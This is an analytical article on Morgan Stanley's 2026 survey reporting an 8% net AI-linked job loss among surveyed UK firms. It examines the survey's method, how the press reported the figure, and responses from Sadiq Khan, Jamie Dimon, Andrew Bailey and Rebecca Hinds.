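# Reactions to Morgan Stanley's finding that AI is costing UK jobs

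## What Morgan Stanley measured and how the press reported it

On 26 January 2026, Bloomberg reported on a survey in which the investment bank Morgan Stanley asked companies in five rich countries how artificial intelligence had affected their staffing over the past year. Insurance Journal reprinted the story. British companies already using AI said it had eliminated a net 8% of their jobs, the largest loss in the five countries, compared with 7% in Japan and 4% in Germany. American companies said it had added 2%. UK unemployment was then close to a five-year high, and the national and trade press quickly picked up the 8% figure.

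Readers disagree about what the finding means. Some take it as an early sign of much wider unemployment. Others blame executives who cut staff before AI had produced the expected benefits, or the rising cost of employing people in Britain. Unions have used the finding to press the government for new protections. All of these groups are arguing over a figure from a few hundred online interviews, so the bank's method matters.

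### The survey

AlphaWise, Morgan Stanley's in-house survey and data unit, conducted 935 online interviews in October 2025, according to Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), a later publication about company boards that gives more detail on the survey's design than the January news stories did. The companies were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Australia. Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), a public summary released ten days after the Bloomberg story, describes the respondents as corporate executives. It omits the UK from its list of countries, apparently by mistake, since the bank names all five elsewhere.

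The companies came from five industries: consumer staples distribution and retail (such as supermarkets), real estate management and development, transportation, health-care equipment and services, and automobiles and components. Morgan Stanley's analysts chose industries they expected AI to affect soon. They left banks, software companies and consultancies for a second survey, which put the British net job loss at 6%, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock*.

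Only companies that had used AI for at least a year could take part. Rachel Fletcher, the bank's head of European sustainability research and a co-author of the study, said in the February Morgan Stanley podcast *AI at Work* that most had used it for more than two years. So the 8% figure applies to experienced users of AI in industries where the bank already expected to see effects.

### How the 8% comes about

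Morgan Stanley's headline measure, net job loss, is the percentage of roles that companies eliminated because of AI, plus the percentage they left unfilled when somebody left, minus the percentage of new hires. If a company with 100 jobs eliminates 11, leaves 12 unfilled and hires 18 new people, its net loss is five jobs.

Those three numbers are in fact the averages Morgan Stanley published for all five countries together, except that the bank gives the result as 4%, not 5%. Rounding probably explains the difference, and the country figures support this. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”* reported those figures; the last column here is calculated from them by subtraction.

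| Country | Jobs lost | New hires | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23% | 15% | −8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% |

ITPro's label "jobs lost" is easy to misread, because the column covers both posts that companies abolished and posts that they did not refill, as HRD's *Global AI job shake-up* made clear for the UK. Leaving a post unfilled need not have involved a dismissal. There is no public breakdown of the British 23% between the two, although Fletcher mentioned a high level of posts not being refilled.

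The UK lost 23% of jobs and gained 15% in new hires, a net loss of 8%. The net losses for all five countries, counting the American gain as a negative, add up to 21, which gives an average of 4.2%. This is the "international average" that Britain doubled in many headlines. (Averaging the components the same way gives 22.4% of jobs lost and 18.2% new hires, so the bank's 4% is right but its rounded components are misleading.) The average includes Britain. The mean loss for the other four countries is 3.25%, and the British figure is about two and a half times that.

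The table's figure for Australia is in doubt. Anghel's *UK companies reported that AI led to 8% net job losses*, a news digest's summary of the Bloomberg story, put the country's net loss at 2%. ITPro's figures of 24 and 20 imply 4%, and rounding can't explain the gap, because numbers that round to 24 and 20 differ by at least three points. One of the two outlets has presumably made a mistake. The discrepancy hardly affects the British comparison, because with Australia at 2% the five-country average is 3.8%, and the UK's 8% is still about double that.

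The table also shows that Britain's above-average net job loss came mainly from low hiring, which most headlines left out. British companies shed 23% of their jobs, within a point of the average and below the figure for Japan, Germany and Australia. Low hiring accounts for 3.2 of the 3.8 points between the British result and the five-country average. Had British firms hired at the German rate of 20%, their net loss would have been 3%, slightly smaller than Germany's. Fletcher also pointed to low hiring in her podcast. Only the comparison with the United States is different, because American firms also lost fewer jobs. That accounts for six of the ten points between the two countries, and hiring accounts for the other four.

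### Industries, company size and productivity

The results varied at least as much by industry as by country. Across all five countries, Morgan Stanley reported a net job loss of 10% among car makers and their suppliers and a net gain of 1% in real estate. For Europe, which in this survey means Britain and Germany, Fletcher reported losses of 13% in the car industry and 3% in transport. The remaining three industries lost 6% to 7%. Fletcher thought the car industry's loss might partly reflect persistently weak sales. The bank has not published an industry breakdown for Britain alone.

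The results varied most by company size. Companies with under 50 staff reported a net gain of 4% in jobs, while those with 501 to 1,000 reported a net loss of 15%. That 19-point gap is almost twice the gap between the UK and the US.

The same executives credited AI with an average productivity gain of 11.5%. Nearly half of the companies reported a gain between 1% and 10%, about a third reported between 11% and 20%, and 14% reported more than 20%. Gains were largest in Australia and smallest in Germany. By industry, they were largest in health care and smallest in real estate. Bloomberg reported the same 11.5% average for British companies, and Fletcher reported 10.8% for American ones. Companies in the two countries therefore reported similar productivity gains, but their results on jobs differed by ten points.

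The bank does not define productivity, but the term usually means output per worker. If the executives used it that way, a British company with an 11.5% gain and 8% fewer workers has raised its total output by less than 3%, while an American company with a 10.8% gain and 2% more workers has raised its output by about 13%. British firms would then have used most of the gain to employ fewer people, and American firms would have used it to grow. HRreview's *AI leaves UK ‘with fewer jobs than it creates’ as hiring slows* drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that British firms were using AI to get more output from the staff they had. These calculations do not support that account, but they rely on this definition of productivity and on executives' estimates of two quantities that are hard to estimate.

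### What Morgan Stanley left out

The bank has not published how AlphaWise found its respondents, how many of the 935 were British, or how it weighted their answers. An even split would give 187 companies per country and about 37 per industry within each country, but the published summaries do not confirm this. Without the British sample size, nobody outside the bank can calculate a margin of error for the British figure of 8%, or judge whether the one-point difference between Britain and Japan is meaningful.

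The weighting could matter even more, because results differed by company size. Suppose that in each of two countries, small companies gain 4% and mid-sized ones lose 15%. If the first country's sample is half small and half mid-sized, its average is a net loss of 5.5%. If the second country's sample is three-quarters small and one-quarter mid-sized, its average loss is 0.75%. The gap of nearly five points comes entirely from the mix of company sizes, not from how companies use AI. Morgan Stanley may well have adjusted for this, but outsiders cannot tell because its public summaries do not include each country's mix of company sizes.

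The executives who answered the survey decided for themselves whether AI was the cause of job losses. A manager who left a post empty in the summer of 2025 might have done so because a chatbot now handled half the work, because sales were poor, because the post had become more expensive, or for all of these reasons. To answer the survey, the manager had to judge how much of that decision to attribute to AI. The bank has not published the wording of the questions, and executives in different countries may have made this judgement differently.

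The survey still has value because it covered five countries in the same month, and its finding of weak British hiring comes from the same source as its foreign figures, which is not true of most international comparisons of AI and jobs. But it is a survey of managers' opinions, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

### Britain in January 2026

People in the UK were already worried about jobs when the story appeared. Six days earlier, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had put unemployment at 5.1% for September to November 2025, up from 4.4% when Labour took office in July 2024. Among people aged 18 to 24 it was 13.7%, according to FE News' *ONS Labour Market Data* (2026). Employers had 734,000 vacancies, slightly more than in the previous quarter but 69,000 fewer than a year before, according to the employers' group CBI (2026). The number of employees on company payrolls had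 fallen by 155,000, or 0.5%, in the year to November. In City AM's *Thousands more jobs lost as UK businesses hold off hiring*, the ONS's director of economic statistics, Liz McKeown, said the year's losses were mainly in retail and hospitality and linked them to weak hiring. Both industries employ many people at or near the minimum wage, which had risen sharply, and all employers had been paying more national insurance, a payroll tax, since April 2025. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, January 2026* (2026) reported the largest quarterly fall in payrolls outside the pandemic, but this included a provisional estimate of about 43,000 jobs lost in December, which the ONS revised to 6,000 a month later.

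### From surveyed firms to the whole country

Bloomberg's story gave the facts a careful reader needed: that the 8% came from British companies' own reports, which five industries they were in, and that all of them had used AI for at least a year. But its opening sentence said that the UK was losing more jobs than it was creating because of AI. The survey cannot support that claim about the whole country, because it has no data on companies without AI, the public sector, or most of the private sector.

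Many other outlets had the same material but kept the opening and trimmed the qualifications. The Independent's *AI job cuts hitting UK hardest, research finds* wrote of "British job losses as a result of AI" running at twice the international average, without listing the industries or mentioning the one-year rule. Morning Star's *AI is taking more jobs than it is creating, research finds* named the industries but said about 8% of positions were disappearing. The line under the headline of Eastern Eye's *UK workers face highest AI job losses among major economies* said British firms were cutting 8% of their workforce, although the article correctly gave the 8% as a net loss. The shorter wording presents a net figure as a gross one and counts posts left empty as posts cut.

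The report that departed furthest from the survey appeared on the same day as the Bloomberg story. *AI drives 8% net job loss in UK, highest among major economies* (2026), published by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak and credited to the Anadolu news agency, opened with a net loss of 8% of jobs in the United Kingdom. The survey could not establish such a loss. The ONS counted 30.2 million employees on British payrolls in December 2025, and 8% of them would be about 2.4 million people. The revised ONS figures show payrolls falling by 121,000 over that year. For both the 8% loss and the ONS figures to be true, employers would have had to create nearly 2.3 million other jobs in twelve months, while the ONS was describing hiring as weak.

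ITPro warned readers that the figures covered only five industries, but it made a smaller version of the same mistake by reporting 8% net losses across those industries in the UK. The survey covered only companies in those industries with at least a year's experience of AI, and those companies may differ a good deal from their competitors.

The trade press had more of the report to work with and was often the more useful source. HRreview explained that companies were letting headcount fall as people left, with few formal redundancies, and passed on the analysts' caution that they had studied a downside case. Parisi's *AI is replacing more jobs in the UK than in other countries* (2026), in the American trade publication HR Brew, correctly reported that jobs had declined in four of the five countries. Some details were still wrong. HRreview contrasted British net losses with the other countries'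 results, as though Japan, Germany and Australia had not also reported losses. Workplace Insight's *Artificial intelligence appears to cut more jobs than it creates* misreported new hires equal to 15% of jobs as a rise of roughly 15% in hiring for roles affected by AI. A company of 100 people that normally hires ten a year would hire between 11 and 12 after a 15% rise, but 15 if new hires equalled 15% of its jobs.

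Outlets also differed on which workers lost out. Bloomberg reported that British employers were most likely to cut early-career jobs requiring two to five years' experience, and HRD extended this to all the countries in the survey. HRreview and Workplace Insight named mid-career staff with two to ten years' experience. Morgan Stanley, in its February summary, reported the heaviest losses among early-career employees, whom it described as people with no previous experience. These descriptions cannot all refer to the same group. The bank's summary should carry more weight than press accounts for the five countries together, but it does not settle which workers lost out most in Britain.

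Many of the reports also set the 8% beside fears about office work. Bloomberg, in its own analysis of official vacancy figures, found that advertised posts in AI-exposed jobs (those where current AI could do, or help with, many of the tasks), such as software developer and consultant, had fallen by 37% since 2022, against 26% for other jobs. That comparison is relevant to Britain, but it has little to do with Morgan Stanley's survey, which covered shops, property, transport, health care and cars. Companies in these sectors, such as supermarket chains, employ programmers too, but the survey did not measure an 8% loss of jobs in the consulting or software industries.

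### Who was responding to the survey

Much of what looked like reaction to the survey predated its publication. The Independent, the Morning Star and HRreview all included a warning of mass unemployment from Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, but he gave it in a speech on 15 January, eleven days before Bloomberg published. The Express Tribune's *AI risks 'mass unemployment' in London* (2026) previewed that speech from excerpts sent to the media. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had talked about AI and the supply of trained workers on BBC radio in December, as Parisi recorded. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan, raised the possibility of civil unrest while discussing AI adoption in general at Davos. HRreview wrote that the findings had "added weight" to such warnings, which is a fair opinion, but none of the three men was commenting on the findings.

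The same goes for most of the other research in these articles. The Independent cited a 2025 count of entry-level vacancies by the job site Adzuna, a Microsoft study from the previous July of occupations exposed to AI, and the views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a universal basic income. ITPro added forecasts from the consultancies Forrester and Oxford Economics. Several outlets reported the 8% figure alongside a survey by the recruitment company Randstad, in which 27% of workers feared that AI would make their jobs disappear; Parisi took the Randstad figure from the Guardian. That survey measured employees' anxiety and is independent of what the executives in Morgan Stanley's survey reported. Readers who saw the two figures in adjacent paragraphs could easily have thought that one confirmed the other.

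Only a few people were speaking about the study or for the stories about it. Fletcher, a study author, called the results an "early warning sign". Rebecca Hinds, who heads the Work AI Institute at the software company Glean, addressed the British figure and told ITPro that executives were treating early investment in AI as a licence to cut staff. Kate Bell, the assistant general secretary of the Trades Union Congress, gave the Morning Star a comment for its report, but she spoke about AI at work in general and did not discuss the survey's numbers.

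Bloomberg quoted Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage brokerage in Chelmsford, as saying that the cost of employing people was driving smaller businesses towards AI and outsourcing. The quotation doesn't mention Morgan Stanley and may have been a general remark about the economy that suited the story. It also doesn't fit the survey well, because companies with fewer than 50 staff were the ones that reported a net gain in jobs. However, that gain is an average for five countries, and small British firms could have done worse.

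## The view that the survey warns of wider unemployment

Morgan Stanley's analysts had expected AI to increase employment. "The magnitude of net job loss surprised us," said Stephen Byrd, the bank's global head of thematic and sustainability research, in its February summary. Byrd thought the results probably showed the worst case for the workforce, but also called them an early warning of what could happen as the technology improved. Rachel Fletcher, who had spoken of an "early warning sign" in January, agreed on Morgan Stanley's podcast that the survey was probably "the most significant downside case" but still an early signal of disruption.

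The survey can be both a worst case for the present and an early warning about later years. Companies with long experience of AI, in industries where analysts expect it to matter soon, should show larger effects than the average company does today. The 8% figure is therefore probably too high for Britain as a whole now, but the national figure could exceed it in later years, when more companies will use AI and the AI will be better.

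Neither analyst said that AI was already pushing up unemployment. Byrd said it was too early to call AI a main force in the labour market, although some signals in the data could point that way. Fletcher said that other factors, such as higher labour costs, might be amplifying the British result, and that it was still difficult to separate AI's effects from those of the wider economy.

### From early adopters to other companies

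The warning depends on an inference: companies that took up AI early lost jobs because of it, and companies that take it up later will use it for similar purposes, so they will lose jobs too. If enough of them do, and the workers can't find jobs elsewhere, unemployment will rise.

The unrepresentative sample doesn't undermine this view, because the early adopters surveyed in 2025 could resemble the average company a few years later. Suppose that companies like those in the survey employ a tenth of Britain's 30.2 million employees. A net loss of 8% would then remove about 240,000 jobs, or 0.8% of the national total, and hiring elsewhere could hide much of that. If companies employing half of all workers lost jobs at the same rate, the loss would be 1.2 million. The tenth and the half are invented, but the example shows why modest national figures today don't refute the warning.

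The inference fails if early adopters differ from the companies that follow them. They may have adopted AI first because they had the most routine work to automate, in which case their losses overstate what is coming. They may also be better run and faster growing than their competitors, in which case their losses understate it. The smallest companies in the survey gained jobs, so if the companies still to adopt AI are mostly small, the average for early adopters is a bad forecast for them.

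The American result is a stronger objection to this view. American companies in the same survey reported similar productivity gains but added jobs, so using AI for a year or more does not by itself lead to a net loss of jobs. Treating the British figure as a forecast means assuming that whatever set British adopters apart from American ones will last, and will also affect British companies that adopt AI later. If the difference was a weak economy, it might be gone in a couple of years.

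The effect could also change with time. A company might cut 8% of its jobs once, as it reorganises around a new tool, and then start hiring again when lower costs bring in customers. Or each new generation of AI might eliminate more jobs. Most of the companies had used AI for more than two years, so the results do not reflect only the first year of use. But the bank's public summaries do not break down the results by length of use, which would help most in judging how the effect changes.

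Some later evidence suggests that more job losses will follow. In October 2026 the accountancy firm Deloitte found that 52% of chief financial officers in Britain expected AI to reduce headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). Most thought AI was still at an early stage, with only a quarter of the planned change achieved. These findings support Byrd's reading, at least for large businesses. But the survey counts finance chiefs rather than jobs, so a company that expects to lose five posts out of 5,000 counts as much as one that expects to lose 500. Investors may be adding to the pressure. Fletcher said that the fifth of European companies reducing headcount most had outperformed those hiring more actively, which she took to mean that investors were rewarding efficiency.

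The Bank of England saw less sign of a general effect in early 2026. Its chief economist, Huw Pill, told the Treasury Committee on 24 February that many companies were adopting AI to raise productivity, but that surveys did not yet show a large reduction in their willingness or ability to employ people (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He called the future an open question. At the same hearing, Megan Greene, an external member of the committee that sets interest rates, raised a problem with all such surveys. Almost every company she visited said it was using AI, but when she asked for details, it often turned out to be ordinary automation. If executives in the AlphaWise survey used the term as loosely, part of the 8% came from older kinds of software, and that part is a weaker guide to what newer AI will do.

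### Khan's speech and the London taskforce

The warnings that newspapers printed beside the survey went much further than Byrd or Fletcher did. Sadiq Khan, for example, said at Mansion House on 15 January 2026 that AI could become "a weapon of mass destruction of jobs", according to the BBC's report *AI will destroy jobs if not controlled, Khan warns*. The City of London's *LADY MAYOR* (2026) confirms the date.

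Khan warned that AI, if used recklessly, could bring "a new era of mass unemployment", greater inequality and a concentration of wealth and power. He also thought it could transform public services and help with cancer care. He expected entry-level jobs to go first, and he thought London was especially exposed because of its finance, professional services and creative industries.

Morgan Stanley's first survey covered none of those industries, so its 8% figure would not have been direct evidence for what Khan said about London, even if he had spoken after its publication. He did have a City Hall poll from November, in which 56% of London workers expected AI to affect their job within a year, though that could include making the job easier.

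Khan announced free AI training for all Londoners and a taskforce to study AI's effect on the city's jobs. In April he appointed Martha Lane-Fox, a co-founder of the travel website lastminute.com, to chair the taskforce. Its other members included officials from the Trades Union Congress and the union Unison, and a founder of the AI company Faculty. By then Khan was calling his approach "rooted in realism" (Mayor of London, *Mayor announces tech pioneer Baroness Lane-Fox as Chair*, 2026).

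The taskforce concluded in July that an AI "jobs apocalypse" was not inevitable. It worked with the Institute for the Future of Work to sort occupations by their exposure to AI and their workers' capacity to adapt. Just over half of London's employment was in occupations with relatively high exposure and above-average capacity to adapt. About 600,000 Londoners worked in occupations with higher exposure and less capacity to adapt, mainly clerical and administrative ones. These workers were disproportionately women, and their pay tended to be below the London average. The 600,000 figure measures vulnerability, and the taskforce did not predict that these people would lose their jobs.

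Lane-Fox said the risk was "not a sudden shock, but a quieter drift" towards fewer entry-level roles and weaker career ladders. This is much closer to what British executives told Morgan Stanley than Khan's language in January was, because the net job loss they reported came mainly from low hiring.

Khan accepted the taskforce's main recommendations, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026). One was a London AI Early Action System, which would combine labour market data with information from employers to spot job losses before they became a crisis. It could follow the labour market over time, which a single survey can't do. The taskforce also proposed a partnership in which employers, workers and educators would redesign jobs together, and a scheme for young Londoners to work with employers on real business problems. It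 wanted the national government to give London more control over skills spending and to test incentives for employers that invest in helping their workers adapt.

The £30 million in the announcement was less new than the plans. Khan put £10.5 million into extending an existing programme for two years, to support about 6,000 young people not in work, education or training. Another £7.3 million went to continuing and expanding careers advice in schools and colleges. The remaining £12 million, which Khan had announced a month earlier, was to help small and medium-sized businesses use AI. Helping companies adopt AI does not necessarily contradict a warning about AI and jobs, because the smallest companies in the AlphaWise survey were the ones that gained jobs.

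In July Khan complained that the debate had become "too polarised". He said that some people claimed AI would solve everything while others predicted mass unemployment, and that neither view helped Londoners to prepare. The press had taken the phrase "mass unemployment" from his own January speech, although reports did not always include the condition he had attached to it.

### Dimon at Davos

Jamie Dimon spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, five days before Bloomberg reported the survey (Pringle, 2026, *Jamie Dimon tells Davos*). His remark about civil unrest concerned a hypothetical case in which driverless vehicles replaced all two million American lorry drivers at once. He said people earning $150,000 a year might end up in jobs paying $25,000. Computer Weekly quoted him as concluding, "you will have civil unrest, so phase it in."

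Dimon was arguing about the speed of change. He assumed that companies would deploy AI and that it would eliminate some jobs, and he expected JPMorgan itself to employ fewer people within five years. *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (Fore, 2026) reported that he wanted companies to retrain and relocate workers and to support their incomes. He would even agree to government limits on mass layoffs "if we have to do that to save society". He admitted that earlier efforts had gone badly, calling the American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade "incredibly poorly done".

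A month later Dimon told investors that it was time to think about what to do if a problem came, though he said he was not predicting one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement* that JPMorgan had already displaced some staff through AI and was offering them other jobs.

Dimon's point about speed is relevant to the survey, although none of this is evidence about British employment. A net job loss of 8% in one year, if repeated across the economy, would be the kind of sudden change he feared. Spread over ten years, it would be less than 1% a year, and employers could manage much of that by not replacing people who retired or left.

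### Bailey and the Industrial Revolution

Andrew Bailey spoke before Khan and Dimon, though his view reads like a reply to theirs. In a BBC radio interview on 19 December 2025, he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which "didn't cause mass unemployment, but it did displace people from jobs". He guessed that AI would have a similar effect. Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (2025) called this his starkest warning yet. In February 2024 he had told the BBC that he did not expect AI to be a mass destroyer of jobs, because "economies adapt" (Hogg, 2024).

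Bailey was still hopeful about growth in December, describing AI as the most likely source of the "next leg up" for the economy, according to eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause ‘Mass Unemployment’* (2025). He said that people with AI skills would find it much easier to get work. He worried about whether companies would still train enough young people to fill senior jobs later, but he was unsure, because junior staff who worked with AI might still advance to those jobs.

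His position is consistent with the survey. British companies cut some jobs and left others unfilled, but the survey did not track the people who had held those jobs, and in principle all of them could have found work elsewhere. Displacement leads to mass unemployment only if other employers don't hire people.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is the weak point, as Bailey himself explained in a speech to Sheffield's cutlery makers in May 2026. Productivity growth rose from about the 1780s, but real wages stagnated until the 1840s, a period economic historians call the Engels Pause. The wages of skilled craft workers fell, and factories took on unskilled workers, including children. A generation of workers can fare badly even if an economy avoids mass unemployment. A weaver who lost a trade in 1790 could have reached the end of a working life before wages recovered.

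Electrification, by contrast, raised real wages and the demand for skilled workers, and the spread of computers and the internet coincided with fairly low unemployment. *Can AI make cutlery?* (Bailey, 2026) calls the answer from history "not clear-cut", which is more guarded than Bailey's guess in December.

Bailey described four ways in which AI could affect employment, drawing on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo:

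- AI replaces people in tasks that it can do more cheaply, as when chatbots take over from customer service agents.
- It creates new tasks that need people. Data scientists are an example.
- It lowers costs, so that companies expand and need more staff for the work that AI can't do. If AI helps doctors to read scans faster, hospitals can treat more patients and may need more doctors.
- It mostly replaces labour, and profits grow at the expense of wages. Total employment can then fall, even while pay rises for the few people with the skills to manage AI systems.

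The AlphaWise survey captured only part of this. Jobs that companies eliminated or left unfilled correspond roughly to replacement, and new hires to a mix of new tasks and expansion. Over twelve months, replacement outweighed the other two effects in the British companies, while the reverse was true in the American companies. But many of the jobs created by lower costs appear outside the company that adopts AI. If a supermarket saves money and cuts its prices, its customers have more to spend in restaurants, and the restaurants may hire. A survey of the supermarket can't count those jobs, or the ones lost at a rival shop whose customers leave.

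Companies can leave posts empty long before new industries appear. Steam power took about eight decades from James Watt's first engine to make its main contribution to growth, and electricity took about four from Thomas Edison's first power station. Bailey expected AI to move faster, but he thought large productivity gains would need new products as well as the automation of existing tasks.

Bailey described a labour market much like the survey's when he gave evidence to MPs in February. Redundancies had not noticeably risen, but wherever he went in the country he found that "firms are just not hiring". His main explanation, however, was that companies had kept more staff than they needed after the pandemic, fearing they would be unable to replace them, and were now letting the numbers fall. He thought higher employment costs also played some part, but that it was hard to say how much each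 cause contributed.

By November, Bailey was describing AI as a support for the economy. He said in Zurich that investment in AI helped to explain why British activity had held up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity*. He mentioned business services in particular but gave no figure for the effect, and he warned that investors might be counting on gains that would arrive late or never.

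### Morgan Stanley's later outlook

Six days after Fletcher's podcast, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won’t let you retire early*, described a much more reassuring report from a large team at the same bank. The team argued that over 150 years, technologies from electrification to the internet had changed the labour force but "did not replace labor". When spreadsheets became common in the 1980s, companies needed fewer bookkeeping clerks, but analysts had time for more complex work and new financial professions appeared. The team expected AI to create jobs in the same way, such as chief AI officers, AI governance specialists and engineers who predict when machines will need repair.

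The report and the survey do not strictly contradict each other, since the report is about the whole economy over decades and the survey is about selected companies over twelve months. They are still hard to reconcile. Even with new hires counted, the survey found net losses in four of the five countries. This surprised Byrd's team because the bank's earlier analysis had predicted job growth. The history of past technologies gives a reason to expect a recovery later, but it doesn't explain why the survey's results differed from that prediction.

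It also assumes that AI will resemble those technologies. On the day of the report, Acemoglu and fellow economists David Autor and Simon Johnson published a paper arguing that it might not. They warned that technologies that purely automate work can make human expertise "less valuable and potentially superfluous". The disagreement is over whether AI will leave the analyst's judgement in demand, as spreadsheets did.

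The bank's next note, in March, was closer to the survey's findings. The bank observed that revenue growth had usually required more staff and that AI was changing this. It drew on a conference of technology, media and telecoms companies, where executives talked mostly about improving results without adding people, often by letting staff numbers fall as workers left. The data company Snowflake had cut about 200 posts in one quarter because of AI and added a net 37 workers, while its revenue grew by 30%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley sees AI jobs surge in 3 areas related to AI*, also reported that the bank saw rising demand for workers in the skilled trades that build data centres, in AI training, and in supervising AI systems.

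Unfilled posts also made up a large part of the survey's result. But a company that grows without adding staff has a net change in jobs of about zero, which is closer to the American figure than to a British loss of 8%. The survey would also have missed most of the new demand, because electricians who build data centres don't generally work for supermarkets or car makers. Such jobs may not help the people who lost theirs. The data-centre company CoreWeave was short of thousands of skilled workers, and said the shortage would last because the skills take years to learn.

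By September the bank was saying that experienced white-collar staff might benefit from AI, but that young people were at greater risk because machines were taking over the tasks that used to lead to a career, according to Walla's *מורגן סטנלי* (2026), an article on an Israeli news site. Of the bank's later statements, this one fits the survey best, because companies across the five countries had reported the heaviest job losses among beginners and had most often retrained or redeployed workers with two to ten years of experience.

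## The view that executives are cutting staff before AI has paid off

Rebecca Hinds thought many companies were cutting jobs before AI could do the work, whereas Khan, Dimon and Bailey all assumed that cuts would come as AI became able to do it. She told ITPro that the British result fitted a "familiar but troubling pattern", in which executives treat early spending on AI tools as a "license to reduce headcount", often before they have shown any real gain in productivity. She thought UK boardrooms seemed especially prone to "cutting first and measuring later".

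The "license" phrase is Hinds's, and ITPro put it in a headline that also named Morgan Stanley's research. The article's opening sentence attributed the warning to "experts", but Hinds was the only expert it quoted about the survey. In their public comments on the results, neither Byrd nor Fletcher accused executives of acting too soon.

Hinds heads the Work AI Institute, the research centre of the software company Glean, according to Glean's *Where research and evidence meet real work*. Glean sells AI agents for the workplace and launched the institute alongside them. Hinds wrote the institute's first major publication with the Stanford professor Bob Sutton, drawing on the experience of more than 100 executives, technologists and researchers, so she has had plenty of contact with companies that are trying to make AI work. But Glean has a commercial interest in advising companies to keep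 staff and give them better tools, because it sells those tools. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) in May that AI could not replace people and would not do so for the foreseeable future. On the other hand, a seller of AI would normally want to emphasise the gains, and Hinds was saying that many customers had yet to show any.

She was making a claim about companies in general and a claim about Britain. The evidence for the general claim is much better.

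### Are British boards different?

British companies shed 23% of their jobs, no higher a share than in Japan, Germany or Australia, which suggests that British boards were not unusually quick to cut. The gap between Britain and the other countries lay in hiring. British companies could in theory have abolished more posts than the others and left fewer unfilled, but Fletcher's remark about unfilled posts in Britain suggests otherwise.

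A weaker version of the claim could still be true. British boards may have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work soon. That would produce the pattern in the survey, but so would expensive labour or poor sales.

Other research gives little sign that British executives are moving faster than their peers abroad. Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, commissions an annual survey of senior leaders at large organisations in eight countries. In Orgvue's *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026), 63% of British organisations expected AI to change their workforce within a year, which put Britain fifth, behind Ireland (75%), Australia (73%), the United States (70%) and Malaysia (65%). Organisations that expect change may not cut jobs, but Britain would probably rank higher if its boards were acting ahead of the evidence.

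Hinds suggested that the British result could stem from shareholder pressure, orders to save money after a period of economic uncertainty, and a political climate "fixated on headcount efficiency". ITPro quoted no evidence from her for any of them.

Shareholder pressure is the explanation with the most support. Fletcher found that the European companies cutting headcount most had outperformed those hiring. Morgan Stanley also reported with its second survey in May that European stock markets had increasingly rewarded companies that "sustainably" reduced headcount, according to Pound Sterling Live. An executive whose investors read that research has a reason to cut whether or not the AI works. Fletcher also said that European companies adopting AI traded at a large discount to their American equivalents, which gives their managers another reason to want quick results.

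The stronger share performance of companies that cut headcount is still thin evidence for Hinds's argument. Morgan Stanley has not said publicly how large the outperformance was or how long it lasted, and the comparison covers headcount cuts of every kind. Good managers may cut staff and also please investors for other reasons. Investors may also be right to expect savings, in which case a higher share price doesn't show that executives cut too early. Above all, shareholder pressure doesn't explain why Britain came out worst. The stock market pattern is European, yet German companies in the second survey reported a net gain of 1% in jobs. American executives also answer to shareholders, but American companies added jobs in the first survey.

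In July 2026 Deloitte (2026) surveyed 58 finance chiefs at major UK companies. According to Deloitte's summary, they named a general drive to control costs as the biggest obstacle to hiring graduates, ahead of AI. This fits one of the causes Hinds gives, orders to save money, but it complicates her overall argument. If companies are holding back on recruitment mainly to save money, they may not be making premature bets on AI.

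The political explanation is the weakest. Hinds gave no example, and it is hard to see how political talk about headcount would affect recruitment at a supermarket or a car maker. By October 2026 ministers were not calling for cuts. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "never leave working people to bear the cost" of the AI revolution, according to The Straits Times. But he said this a year after AlphaWise's interviews, so it doesn't show what the political climate was in 2025.

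### Had the gains arrived?

The 11.5% productivity gain that British executives reported is weak evidence for or against Hinds's view, although it seems to contradict it. Many of the executives had presumably also approved the job cuts, which would give them a strong motive to believe the cuts were working. AlphaWise's published results also don't show whether the gains came before or after the cuts, which is the point in dispute.

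Cutting staff can also raise measured productivity without any help from AI. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output, and the company then cuts eight jobs because sales look weak. If the remaining 92 people keep output at 100 for a while by working harder and putting off maintenance, output per worker rises by 8.7%. A manager who had bought an AI tool that year could easily credit the tool for the gain.

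This can't explain all of the reported gains, because American executives reported similar gains while adding jobs. An unreliable figure also doesn't prove that the true gain was zero. To show that companies cut too early, Hinds would need independent measurements of output from before and after the cuts, and Morgan Stanley has published none.

Other researchers have also found a gap between what executives believe about AI and what they can demonstrate. John Graham of Duke University told Fortune (2026) in March that the productivity gains executives perceived were more wished for than realised. That month, Orgvue (2026) reported that 89% of senior leaders admitted relying on instinct for key decisions, while only a third consistently used data. Hinds's later research, the Work AI Index 2026, found that workers widely used AI and saved time with it, but that their organisations gained little,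 according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Babysitting the Machine*. When an employee finishes a report an hour early, the company gains only if somebody puts that hour to use.

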